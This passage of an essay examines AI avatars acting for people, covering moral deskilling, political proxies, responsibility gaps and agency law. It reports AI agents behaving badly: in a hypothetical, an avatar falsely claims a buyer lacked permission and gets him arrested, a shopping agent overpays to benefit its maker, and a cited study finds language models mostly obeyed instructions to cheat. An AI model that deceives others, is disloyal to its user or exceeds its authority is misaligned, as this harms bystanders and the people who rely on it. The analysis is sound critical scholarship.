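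*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes a Kantian objection to moral deference, which holds that morality requires people to act because of their duty and not merely in accordance with it. Someone who visits a sick aunt only because a friend told him to does not meet this standard. Deference may have other problems too. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers whether there is any moral knowledge to pass on, whether one person can pass it to another by telling them, and whether relying on testimony damages a person's character.

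The argument may still apply to an accurate avatar, even though the avatar puts forward the family's own views. Parents who wrote a norm about reporting grave threats presumably know why they did, but their norms may not settle what to do when two of them conflict. The system then supplies the answer, and if the parents accept it because the system is usually right, they are deferring on the hardest part of the question. An explanation of which argument defeated which weakens the third premise, because parents who read it may come to see why the answer was right. But the house has already acted by then, so its action was not based on their understanding.

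One reply is that people defer to others all the time, and nobody thinks less of them for it. They ask a doctor whether another round of treatment would be cruel, or a calm friend whether an angry email is fair, and they leave most legislation to representatives. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, and that understanding matters in ways that knowledge does not. It denies that this makes relying on testimony bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the assumption that there is anything wrong with deferring. Deference can also be a way of treating someone properly. If the teenager tells his father how the police treat boys his age, the father may do better to believe him than to insist on working it out alone.

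These replies seem right about single decisions. Hills identifies something valuable that deference leaves out, but a family facing an urgent choice may have good reason to do without it. The replies are less reassuring about families that defer every time.

### Skills that fade

In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to a 2015 paper by Shannon Vallor, who compared it to what happened to machinists and artisans when automation made their skills less valuable.

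The argument has three premises. The first is that judging well is a skill, since people learn through practice to notice what matters in a situation and how much it matters. The second is that such skills fade without practice, and the third is that a machine that makes moral decisions for people takes away their chances to practise. Practical wisdom and good character depend on these skills, so people who routinely delegate moral decisions risk losing both. They also become worse at noticing when the machine is wrong, which is a particular problem for avatars, because the people they represent are supposed to correct them.

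Vallor did not think this outcome was inevitable, because technology could also build moral skills, but she saw little pressure from markets or the wider culture for it to do so. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) borrow a test from David Krakauer for whether a tool strengthens an ability or replaces it. The test is to take the tool away and see what people can still do. People who trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus strengthened their ability. If people's ability has declined when the tool is gone, the tool was replacing it.

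For avatars, the weakest premise is the one about lost practice. Nobody practised deciding in half a second whether a car should swerve, so a driver loses no skill when an avatar's norms determine the choice. Writing norms can also be a form of practice. A family deciding whether its smart speaker should report threats may do more moral thinking in one evening than it has done together in months. The argument applies fully only where the avatar replaces something people used to do, such as parents talking to each other about their son.

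### Views that would have changed

Taking part in a discussion also changes what people think. If the neighbours discuss their entrance camera in person, Ana might explain that a former partner once used recordings like these to track her movements. Carla, who wanted to keep the recordings for 30 days, might then accept 7. Her avatar would still request 30 because it has only her earlier view.

The argument is that people often revise their views when they hear others' reasons, that these revisions are part of what makes the result of a discussion worth having, and that a representative with a fixed record cannot make them. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that a citizens' assembly's recommendations are more than an average of the opinions its members arrived with, because members come to understand one another's views and use them to improve weak proposals. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*,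 a paper on personalised language models, adds that people's values often change and that they do not always recognise their own values. On that view, a record may be out of date or incomplete even before a discussion begins.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) extends the worry to whole societies. The paper's example is the nineteenth century, when many people held views about slavery and the role of women that hardly anyone would defend now. If those people had handed their moral decisions to machines, the machines would have kept applying the same views, because moral progress needs people who disagree with what is currently accepted.

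They illustrate the point with Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds unknown animals on a beach that look just like them. If he had fixed in advance which features of an animal matter, he would miss anything new about these ones, even if they spoke to him as he was about to boil them. Lara and Deckers thought that computers would always have this limitation, because they can only apply criteria specified beforehand. That describes the norms in the Autonomous Jiminy well, but it describes current language models poorly, since they would be unlikely to overlook an animal's ability to speak.

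A more flexible avatar can update Carla's position, but she does not learn what changed it. Suppose it hears Ana's story, correctly predicts that Carla would give way, and settles for 7 days. A month later Carla, who has not heard the story, complains to Ana that the recordings are useless, and Ana has to explain it all again to someone who is annoyed. An avatar that keeps Carla's view fixed ignores what she would have learned, while one that updates it acts on a change of mind she has not had. The only full remedy is to relay the story to Carla, although Habermolt's users rarely revise what their agents say for them.

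### Advisors and Socratic assistants

Some philosophers have designed software that leaves the decision with the person. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start by observing that people often fail to meet their own moral standards. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of, and someone who cares about animals buys eggs because of the picture on the box. Their advisor would take the user's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts, assess how well each option meets the criteria, and recommend the best, perhaps with a ranking of the others.

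They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives the same verdict for everyone, but the advisor takes its values from the user, so it tells people what they ought to do given their own principles. If users have never worked out their principles, the software could infer some from their answers to questions about particular cases. Built-in filters would stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal.

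Giubilini and Savulescu claim that an artificial moral advisor would enhance people's autonomy, partly because its advice would sometimes be unwelcome. If a user enters utilitarian principles, the advisor might tell her to give half her income to charity. She could decide to give a third, or conclude that she is not a utilitarian. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and judgments about cases the search for reflective equilibrium.

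The user of an artificial moral advisor thinks when she sets it up and when its advice surprises her, but otherwise it gives her little reason to think. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* also objects that such advisors judge right and wrong from a given set of values, which may no longer be the user's own. Working designs nevertheless exist, such as the one in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which combines several language models.

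Lara and Deckers want the software to ask questions instead. The user proposes a judgment, and the assistant tests it as Socrates tested his companions' definitions. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, it would supply evidence, clarify concepts, check the logic, point out the user's limitations and advise on how to carry out a decision. The mother who reads her son's messages every night might have to explain why her reasons would not also allow her employer to read hers. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later expanded the design into SocrAI, a conversational program also meant to develop users' own ability to evaluate their moral beliefs.

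The assistant would not be entirely neutral, because Lara and Deckers also want it to assess whether a judgment is ethically plausible, and its designers would have to decide what counts as plausible. But this design addresses Hills's concern better than the advisor does, because a user who has defended a conclusion against objections has at least had to look for the reasons behind it.

It is unclear whether the user becomes a better judge. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. There is a little evidence that practice with software helps. In *Agora*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had university students practise finding consensus with the help of AI personas. In a preliminary study with 44 students, those who could listen to the personas explain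 their views reported better problem-solving skills and more internal deliberation than those who saw only how support was distributed. They also wrote better consensus statements. But these results come from the exercise itself, so they don't show whether the students would argue any better at a real meeting.

Chwalisz and colleagues describe Cartographer, a tool from Plural Reality that is already used in Japanese assemblies. After an expert speaks, each member uses it to work out what they think and what they do not yet understand. The members then look at the results together on a screen before they begin to talk. Delacroix (2025) similarly proposes, in *Designing with Uncertainty*, chatbot interfaces where people could explore tentative thoughts before taking them into public debate.

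None of these tools can replace an avatar when a decision must be made in half a second, or when asking the parents would reveal the secret. But they could help people prepare one. A Socratic assistant could question the household about its norms before the speaker is first used, and again after any decision that depended on a conflict between those norms.

### A proxy for every citizen

The same dispute arises in politics, where citizens might lose their part in democratic debate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, makes the case for AI representatives. Elected representatives exist because citizens cannot all be in the room for every decision, but votes convey very little of what citizens want, since an election forces many issues into one choice and a ballot measure allows only yes or no. A proxy that had learned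 a citizen's views could answer far more questions in much more detail. It would vote when her position was clear and ask her when it was not. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on legislation, and citizens would step in on the issues they cared about most.

This case is strongest for people who currently have little say. Poorer citizens vote less often, and a minority spread thinly across many districts may never elect anyone. If everyone had equal access to a proxy, both groups would have more influence. AI Frontiers would extend representation to children, future generations and animals. Without a proxy, they often have no voice at all, so it makes little sense to object that they miss the experience of debate. However, future generations and animals cannot authorise or correct whoever speaks for them.

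In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Lowry Pressly (2026) argues that AI agents are unsuitable partners in democratic deliberation. Pressly imagines Citibot, a free, publicly owned agent that reasons at least as well as people, gets its facts right and never loses patience, so that the argument does not depend on the faults of current systems. Citizens could discuss politics with it at any hour.

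Pressly's first claim is that Citibot could not be a citizen's equal in the way democracy requires. When two citizens argue, each can recognise that they might have been in the other's position, but a citizen could not have been born a computer program. The citizen can also close the app when she likes, while Citibot has to answer whenever she opens it. Citibot will not live under the laws they discuss, and no court can punish it for breaking them. Finally, it does not share a world with her. People who argue on a bus are still on the same bus afterwards, which reminds them that they have to govern themselves together.

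The second claim concerns the effects of talking to Citibot, even just for practice. Other citizens may come to seem slow and ill-informed next to such a fluent partner, which would weaken people's confidence that ordinary people can govern themselves. Citizens who let software sort good arguments from bad may get worse at doing so themselves. Pressly also describes an emotional effect, a loss of patience with opponents who are rude, confused or stubborn. Citibot will put up with any insult, so it may also teach bad manners. Citizens would also lose the practice in putting up with one another that they get even from meetings that end without agreement.

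Pressly acknowledges that AI mediators have made people more tolerant of opposing views in some studies, but replies that people may tolerate a view rephrased by software without tolerating the neighbour who holds it. Pressly also accepts that some people leave a heated argument with less faith in democracy. The educational value of debate therefore depends heavily on how the debate goes.

Unlike Citibot, a proxy speaks for a citizen who will live under the law, whom the police can arrest, and whose position another citizen could have been in. Much of the case against Citibot as a partner is therefore weaker against a proxy, but the claim about education is stronger. Someone who argues with Citibot at least practises arguing, while someone who sends a proxy may do nothing at all. Chwalisz and colleagues similarly argue that simulated deliberations that use agents trained to represent participants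 leave people no chance to exercise any of the skills that deliberation requires.

AI Frontiers raises the same worry about its own proposal. People form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so those preferences do not already exist for software to discover. A citizen who came to believe her proxy's account of her views might end up with no convictions of her own. AI Frontiers accepts that society may decide to limit AI to helping people deliberate and build consensus. The mediator that Tessler and colleagues describe fits within that limit, since people still write and criticise the opinions themselves. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) warns that discussions held entirely between people's "digital twins" would lose the benefits of dialogue for the social fabric.

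How much practice in moral thinking citizens lose to a proxy depends on what they would have done without it. Few people would have discussed the hundredth measure on a ballot with anyone, so they lose almost no practice when a proxy votes on it, and they gain a say. But if the proxy also votes on whether to close the local school, they may skip a meeting they would otherwise have attended.

### What researchers have tested

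Experiments on moral advice show that people give considerable weight to the reasons an AI offers. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted a classic experiment on group pressure for 165 people in Russia. Participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, and in 12 of them, three of the four groups first heard answers that went against what most people think right. One group heard these answers from actors on a video call who posed as fellow participants. The other two heard recordings presented as an AI, which gave one group only answers and the other answers with a sentence or two of justification. The fourth group, a control, heard no answers.

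On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the group that heard people scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers scored 1.56. The recorded reasons were brief appeals to principles such as minimising harm, and they supported unpopular conclusions. Reasons may therefore not protect people from blind deference, since a short justification may persuade people without giving them much understanding.

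In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 per cent of participants reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading a language model's counterargument. The paper compares this with earlier findings that people typically give others' advice a weight of only 20 to 30 per cent. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts people who changed sides and the other measures how far people move towards advice. One possible explanation in the paper is that people look for obvious errors and, if they find none, accept an answer that seems good enough. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested also changed moral judgments, and the change lasted at least two weeks.

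People are more cautious about letting AI act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option. For example, the third advisor might tell a parent who puts family first to take a promotion because the money would help her care for her children.

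When participants chose which advisor to ask, they picked the third advisor most often, in 40 per cent of cases. Many seem to have wanted a challenge they could take seriously, which is encouraging for Socratic assistants. When they considered new tasks, their choices shifted towards the advisor that matched both their decision and their reasons, though no advisor was a consistent favourite. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12 per cent of choices about consultation, but in 38 per cent of choices about letting an advisor act for them. The tasks and the delegation were hypothetical, and participants' questionnaire scores may not have matched what they would actually have decided.

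Some people repeatedly ask chatbots for moral verdicts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real chatbot use can disempower people, describes a group of conversations in which the AI consistently acted as a moral arbiter. Users asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges, and often adopted the AI's standards. These conversations are examples of heavy reliance and don't represent how most people use chatbots.

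These studies test influence and willingness to delegate, but not whether people judge worse after months of delegating. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reports that there is almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to deliberate. The nearest evidence is about other skills. Pressly cites a 2025 MIT study in which students who wrote essays with a language model found the work easier but were less inclined to evaluate the model's output. Pressly also lists a 2025 observational study at several centres that reported a risk of doctors losing skills after using AI in colonoscopies. Moral judgment may decline in the same way, but people exercise it in so many parts of life that losing some occasions to practise it might make little difference.

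Researchers have tested the prediction that AI makes people more alike, but mainly in creative work. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled experiments in which AI made individuals' ideas or stories better or more original but less varied across the group. Habermolt's agents gave similar opinions for different users, but this does not show that the users' own views had converged. No one has tested the full loop that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno fear, in which AI makes people's views more uniform and developers then train new models on what those people write.

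Krakauer's test suggests a way to study skill loss directly. Researchers could have avatars settle questions for some households and ask other households to settle similar questions themselves. After a year, they would take the avatars away, give everyone unfamiliar cases, and compare how well the two groups noticed what mattered and explained their choices. Until someone runs such a study, moral deskilling through avatars is a plausible hypothesis with no direct evidence.

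### When being represented is enough

In many decisions, people mainly want the result to reflect their interests and settled views. The neighbours need to know how long the camera keeps its recordings, but most would happily skip the meeting. The same is true of a ballot measure on drainage or a car's choice in an emergency. An accurate, authorised avatar gives people most of what they want here, and gives some a say they would not otherwise have had.

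Other decisions lose something when the person has not thought about them, however good the result. Somebody else has a claim on that person's attention, and an avatar cannot give it for them. A defendant is entitled to jurors who listened to the evidence, and a program that perfectly predicted each juror's vote would not provide that. Someone who receives an apology wants the person apologizing to have understood what they did wrong. The teenager in the smart home can likewise expect his parents to think about what should happen to him, and perhaps to ask him why he was smoking.

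People also need to do their own thinking when they have not yet formed a view, as with the two conflicting norms in the smart-speaker household. An avatar that chooses for them may choose well, but working out a view together may change how family members see each other.

The two kinds of decision are often stages of the same decision. The people who set the priorities for allocating kidneys should debate them at length, in person, with patients present. They then don't need to debate again each time a kidney becomes available, as long as they revisit the rules from time to time. The smart home could work the same way. Consulting the parents when the sensors detect marijuana would give the boy away, but the parents could have talked to him about it when they installed the sensors.

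## Who is responsible for what an avatar says or does?

Ben, one of the three neighbours who share an entrance camera, sells a lamp online and tells the buyer to collect it from the hall. The camera films a stranger walking out with a parcel. Ben's only instruction to his avatar was to make sure somebody deals with thefts. The avatar tells the other avatars that Ben gave nobody permission to take anything, although it has access to his message to the buyer. Ana didn't want to involve the police, and her avatar had been arguing against it, but now it gives in. The system sends the recording to the police, who hold the buyer overnight. He loses a day's pay. Ben and Ana hear about it the next morning.

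The buyer never agreed to this procedure and had no avatar in it, so he can fairly ask who should be held responsible for his night in a cell. Suppose a software company developed the avatars and a management company runs the procedure for the building.

| Party | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | That he had invited the buyer, but not what his avatar was claiming | His instructions, and whether to use an avatar at all |
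| Ana | That she wanted the police kept out, but not that her avatar had given way | The same as Ben, for her own avatar |
| Software company | How its avatars behave in tests, but nothing about the lamp | The avatars' training, and whether they check a claim before making it |
| Management company | That claims nobody had seen could send a recording to the police | The rules of the procedure, and whether a person has to approve the result |

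Ben was the only one who knew that the claim was false, and he did not know that his avatar was making it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will inevitably do some harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He holds that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the operating instructions divide responsibility between maker and user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes. This division fails when a machine goes on learning after its sale, because neither maker nor owner can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns by trial and error to gallop, which saves battery power, and then runs into a child.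 The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

The size of the gap depends on how the machine works. As Matthias points out, people can inspect and correct the explicit rules of a symbolic system, but they cannot look up what a neural network has stored. The norms in the Autonomous Jiminy are explicit rules, so anyone could find a bad one and trace it to the stakeholder who wrote it. Ben's avatar runs on a language model, which is a neural network, so people cannot inspect it in this way.

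Even for language models, the argument proves less than it seems to, because people who sell or run a risky device can be answerable for the risk without foreseeing each accident. The software company could not have predicted a false claim about this lamp, but it could have predicted that its avatars would sometimes contradict their own records. Matthias allows in a footnote that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might similarly be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

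*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reviews the main replies to Matthias. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci would close the responsibility gap by tracing a machine's actions back to the people behind it. Sven Nyholm compares those people to supervisors, who answer for subordinates even when they do not control each act. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, because if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if we cannot, the demand for a culprit is misplaced. Christian List suggests that some AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, as companies do. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon think that much of this debate repeats an older dispute about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment.

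Tracing works well for the lamp, as long as we do not expect it to lead to a single person. A 2020 report for the European Commission, which Danaher summarises, distinguishes five gaps: nobody to explain the harm in public, nobody to blame, nobody to pay, nobody with a duty to prevent it, and nobody who tries to take responsibility. Different people can fill these gaps. The management company can pay the buyer even if it is not to blame, the software company has a duty to fix the avatar, and Ben can apologise and explain about the message.

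People seem willing to hold developers responsible for what an AI system does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged chains of events involving an AI system and the humans around it. Participants still held developers causally responsible when they thought the AI had played a leading part, and they rated the user as less responsible when the story included a developer. But people can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the human user takes the blame for a system that others designed and control. Ben is an obvious candidate for such blame because his name is on the false claim.

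### Sparing people a hard choice

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which most writers on the subject treat as a defect. His argument concerns tragic choices, where moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves some wrong, as when a doctor has two patients and one ventilator. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict (illusionism), getting someone else to choose (delegation), or making the choice and living with the guilt and blame (responsibilisation).

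Delegating a moral choice usually moves its burden onto another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. Today's machines presumably feel no distress, so delegating to one could remove the burden instead of moving it. This works only if people also stop holding whoever delegated the choice responsible for it, which means leaving the responsibility gap open. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he shares Vallor's worry about moral deskilling.

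Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice does not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be. He compares it to the decision of two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to settle it. Another objection is that companies could use machines to disguise their part in a harm. Danaher would therefore require people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. Social insurance funds could compensate people for serious harm that nobody anticipated.

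None of this excuses anyone for the buyer's arrest, because the avatar got a fact wrong and nobody faced a tragic choice. A better test is the case of S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. Letting a machine decide would spare them a terrible choice. But unlike the farmers' arbitrator, a machine that predicts S's wishes presents the decision to her family as her own. This may comfort them, and they are entitled to that comfort if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, they come close to what Danaher calls illusionism, because they believe they only carried out her wishes. An ethics committee could make the decision for them without attributing it to S.

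Danaher also suggests that an opaque system is sometimes preferable, because a system that explains its trade-offs returns the burden of the choice to people. But opacity would defeat the purpose of an avatar, because its principal needs to know what it said. An avatar also does little to distance its principal from the choice. If Carla's avatar votes to give a kidney to one patient, the other patient's family will see Carla's name beside the vote. Danaher's argument therefore gives some support to a central system that decides between stakeholders, but very little to avatars that decide in their names.

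### Cheating by vague instruction

The buyer may suspect that Ben kept his instruction vague because he preferred not to know how his avatar would get results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take advantage of vagueness this way. Participants saw ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

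| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Machine: participants specified what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Machine: participants chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples to train it | about 50% |
| Machine: participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

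The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, made delegation optional and produced almost the same figures among those who delegated. The figure for the dial overstates the dishonesty, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

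In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for humans and those for machines. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, three of the four language models complied 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, 79 per cent, but about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to comply.

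The same team then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, with a 35 per cent tax on it going to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions. This time people asked machines to be slightly less honest than human agents, wanting them to declare 83 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents.

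This replication came from the same paper, and the models it tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are old by late-2026 standards, so current ones may comply less. Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an earlier experiment, found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Unlike a false die roll, which benefits only the cheat, contributing in this game protects both the group and the contributor, so the two findings are compatible.

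An avatar that chooses its own strategy needs only a goal, so its principal is in much the same position as the participants with the dial. To get the same result with explicit rules, Ben would have had to write "say that nobody had permission", and most people would hesitate to write that. A human representative might also have refused to say it. When Ben gives a vague goal to a compliant avatar, no person has to confront the lie. His vagueness is not evidence of bad intentions, since he may never have imagined that his avatar would say anything false. But he deserves more blame if he was vague on purpose, and the instruction alone does not show whether he was.

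Köbis and colleagues also tested six ways of warning the models against cheating. Three of the four models still cheated most of the time on the die task when given general reminders about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own instructions. If avatars are similar, the software company cannot rely on a general commitment to honesty. Someone who knows what the building's disputes are about has to write specific bans, and the management company is best placed to do so. Köbis and colleagues also recommend that people always have the option not to delegate. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves.

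### Authority and loyalty

The law has long dealt with people who act for others. Suppose Ben had asked a friend to deal with the theft, and the friend had told the neighbours the same falsehood. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, a human agent's authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be needed for the task, even if the principal never mentioned it. In a case cited in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. Ben's friend would presumably have authority to report a missing parcel without asking him, but not to make up facts about what Ben had agreed to.

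An agent who exceeds this authority is liable for the excess. If a principal allows 100 dollars for sending a document and the agent spends 150, the agent may have to pay the other 50. Principals therefore have a reason to argue that the agent exceeded its authority or was never their agent, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists these as their usual defences. When the agent is a person, that person can still be made to pay. If courts treated Ben's avatar as his agent and accepted the same defence, the buyer would have a claim only against a program that owns nothing.

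American law avoids this result by denying that programs can be agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of the law, calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the *Restatement* says this is the position "at present", and that scholars disagree about whether it should change. Some would apply more of agency law as systems become more independent. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman objects that agency law is least useful when a system escapes its user's control, because principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority.

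Chesterman seems right about the lamp. If the avatar is only an instrument, Ben cannot claim that it exceeded its authority. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay.

But it is unclear whose instrument an avatar is. The airline ran its own chatbot, whereas Ben only gives instructions to an avatar that one company built and another admitted to the procedure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws largely on Indian law, expects courts to hold the deployer responsible, meaning the organisation that can configure, constrain and shut down the system. In the building, this is mainly the management company. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises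 the work of the legal scholar Anat Lior, who would apply strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and put much of the burden on manufacturers. Lior also accepts that a system may have several principals who are liable together, which fits avatars better than looking for one owner.

Agents also owe their principals loyalty. A human agent who buys goods for 9,000 dollars may not bill the principal for 10,000 and keep the difference. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a similar case in software, where a shopping agent finds an item for 425 dollars but buys it for 450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless does not rule this out, because none of those aims specifies whose interests come first.

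A disloyal avatar is more dangerous in a moral dispute, where there is no price to reveal its disloyalty. In the smart-speaker example, the manufacturer wants to collect data and the household wants privacy. If the manufacturer also supplies the household's avatar, it can profit whenever that avatar concedes too early. A human lawyer who worked for both sides would have an obvious conflict of interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the duty of loyalty has to fall on someone else, such as the deployer, because software cannot have duties. The household could then sue the speaker's manufacturer over a disloyal avatar. Letting the household get its avatar from another company would be simpler.

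Loyalty to a principal has limits, because no principal can authorise an agent to break the law. *Governing AI Agents* argues that AI agents should also serve wider social interests, not only their users'. A loyal avatar would have pressed Ben's case about thefts but would not have misled the others about the buyer.

If Ana can disown her avatar's concession afterwards, the other neighbours cannot rely on anything it agrees to, but if she cannot, she is bound by a position she never took. Under the rule of ostensible authority, whether she is bound depends on what she led the neighbours to believe her avatar could agree to. She could therefore announce in advance that it has no authority to agree to police involvement, without revealing what she would settle for on other points. Nobody could then reasonably rely on such a concession.

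The police, too, needed to know whose claim they had received. Pattison and colleagues think online agents should disclose their purpose and the person who authorised them. In the building, that disclosure should have included a note that Ben had not seen the claim. An officer who read the note might have telephoned him before holding anyone.

### Can software hold a power of attorney?

A person could try to settle this question by formally appointing software. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers patients who name a chatbot to make medical decisions for them if they lose capacity, and calls for the law to clarify the chatbot's status. The documents patients use now assume that the appointee is human. According to Baker McKenzie's *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on Living Wills and health care proxies*, a health care proxy designates an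 individual to make the decisions. A 2026 bill in the Hawaii State Legislature also defines an agent as an "individual" appointed under a power of attorney for health care. Under wording like this, a patient cannot appoint software, though a human proxy could still consult it.

Most American states also restrict who may serve as a health care agent. Nolo's *State Restrictions on Health Care Agents* explains that some states presume that certain candidates, such as doctors, may have a personal interest in the patient's treatment. The same suspicion would apply to a company whose avatar recommended treatments that the company sold.

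Several states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and bills pending in other states in June 2026. It criticises such laws as premature. However, AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor had already signed a bill that The Regulatory Review describes as pending.

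Ohio's House Bill 469 would deal with proxies more directly. Its sponsor told Fox News that he wanted to stop AI from acquiring a spouse's legal powers, such as power of attorney or the right to make medical and financial decisions. Under the bill, AI systems could not own property or bear liability, and users would be liable instead (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in committee in April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Making users liable would at least give the buyer someone to sue. But it would put the cost on Ben, who had less control over the false claim than either company, unless he could recover some of it from them.

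Legal personhood would not help the buyer much either, because an avatar without money could not compensate him. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a flood of activity by AI agents for which no entity is responsible. This could happen with an avatar if its principal moved away and its developer went out of business. The simplest precaution is to stop an avatar from taking part once nobody is responsible for it.

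### Records, limits and confirmations

Much of the dispute about the lamp would be easy to settle if the management company had kept the right records. It would need Ben's instruction in his own words, any formal rule the software derived from it, the information available to the avatar, and the fact or norm behind each claim. If the records showed that the avatar had access to the message and ignored it, the software company would be mainly at fault. If they showed that Ben had told the avatar to get the police involved whatever it took, much of the blame would be his.

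When several programs handle an instruction in turn, the records also have to show what each one passed on. Haklidir proposes a log of every handover, with the time, the circumstances and the part of the original consent that the next machine received. A system could use the log to calculate how far the permission has drifted:

Scope creep = 1 − |C ∩ S| / |C|

S is the set of acts the person originally consented to, C is the set that the last machine treats as permitted, and the bars give the number of acts in a set. If Ben's avatar treats ten kinds of act as permitted and Ben agreed to seven of them, the score is 0.3. The score is better as a warning than as a measure of harm because the formula gives every act equal weight, so accusing a man of theft adds no more to the score than asking for a postponement.

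Records help only after an avatar has acted, so avatars also need limits. Zhang and Xu (2026) suggest in *Delegation Rights* that platforms should have to admit agents that operate people's online accounts if they meet verifiable standards, including explicit authorisation, revocability and auditable records, but could refuse the rest. The management company could set similar conditions for avatars. It could also forbid avatars to make factual claims about an identifiable person unless their principal had supplied the facts. That rule would have stopped the claim about the buyer.

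Finally, someone should confirm any step that could seriously harm an outsider. The recording would have been just as useful to the police the next morning, so the system could have waited for Ben to look at it. But if Ben had to approve fifty statements a week, he would soon stop reading them, and his approval would make him easier to blame without giving him any more control. The system should therefore ask only about accusations and other steps that are hard to reverse.

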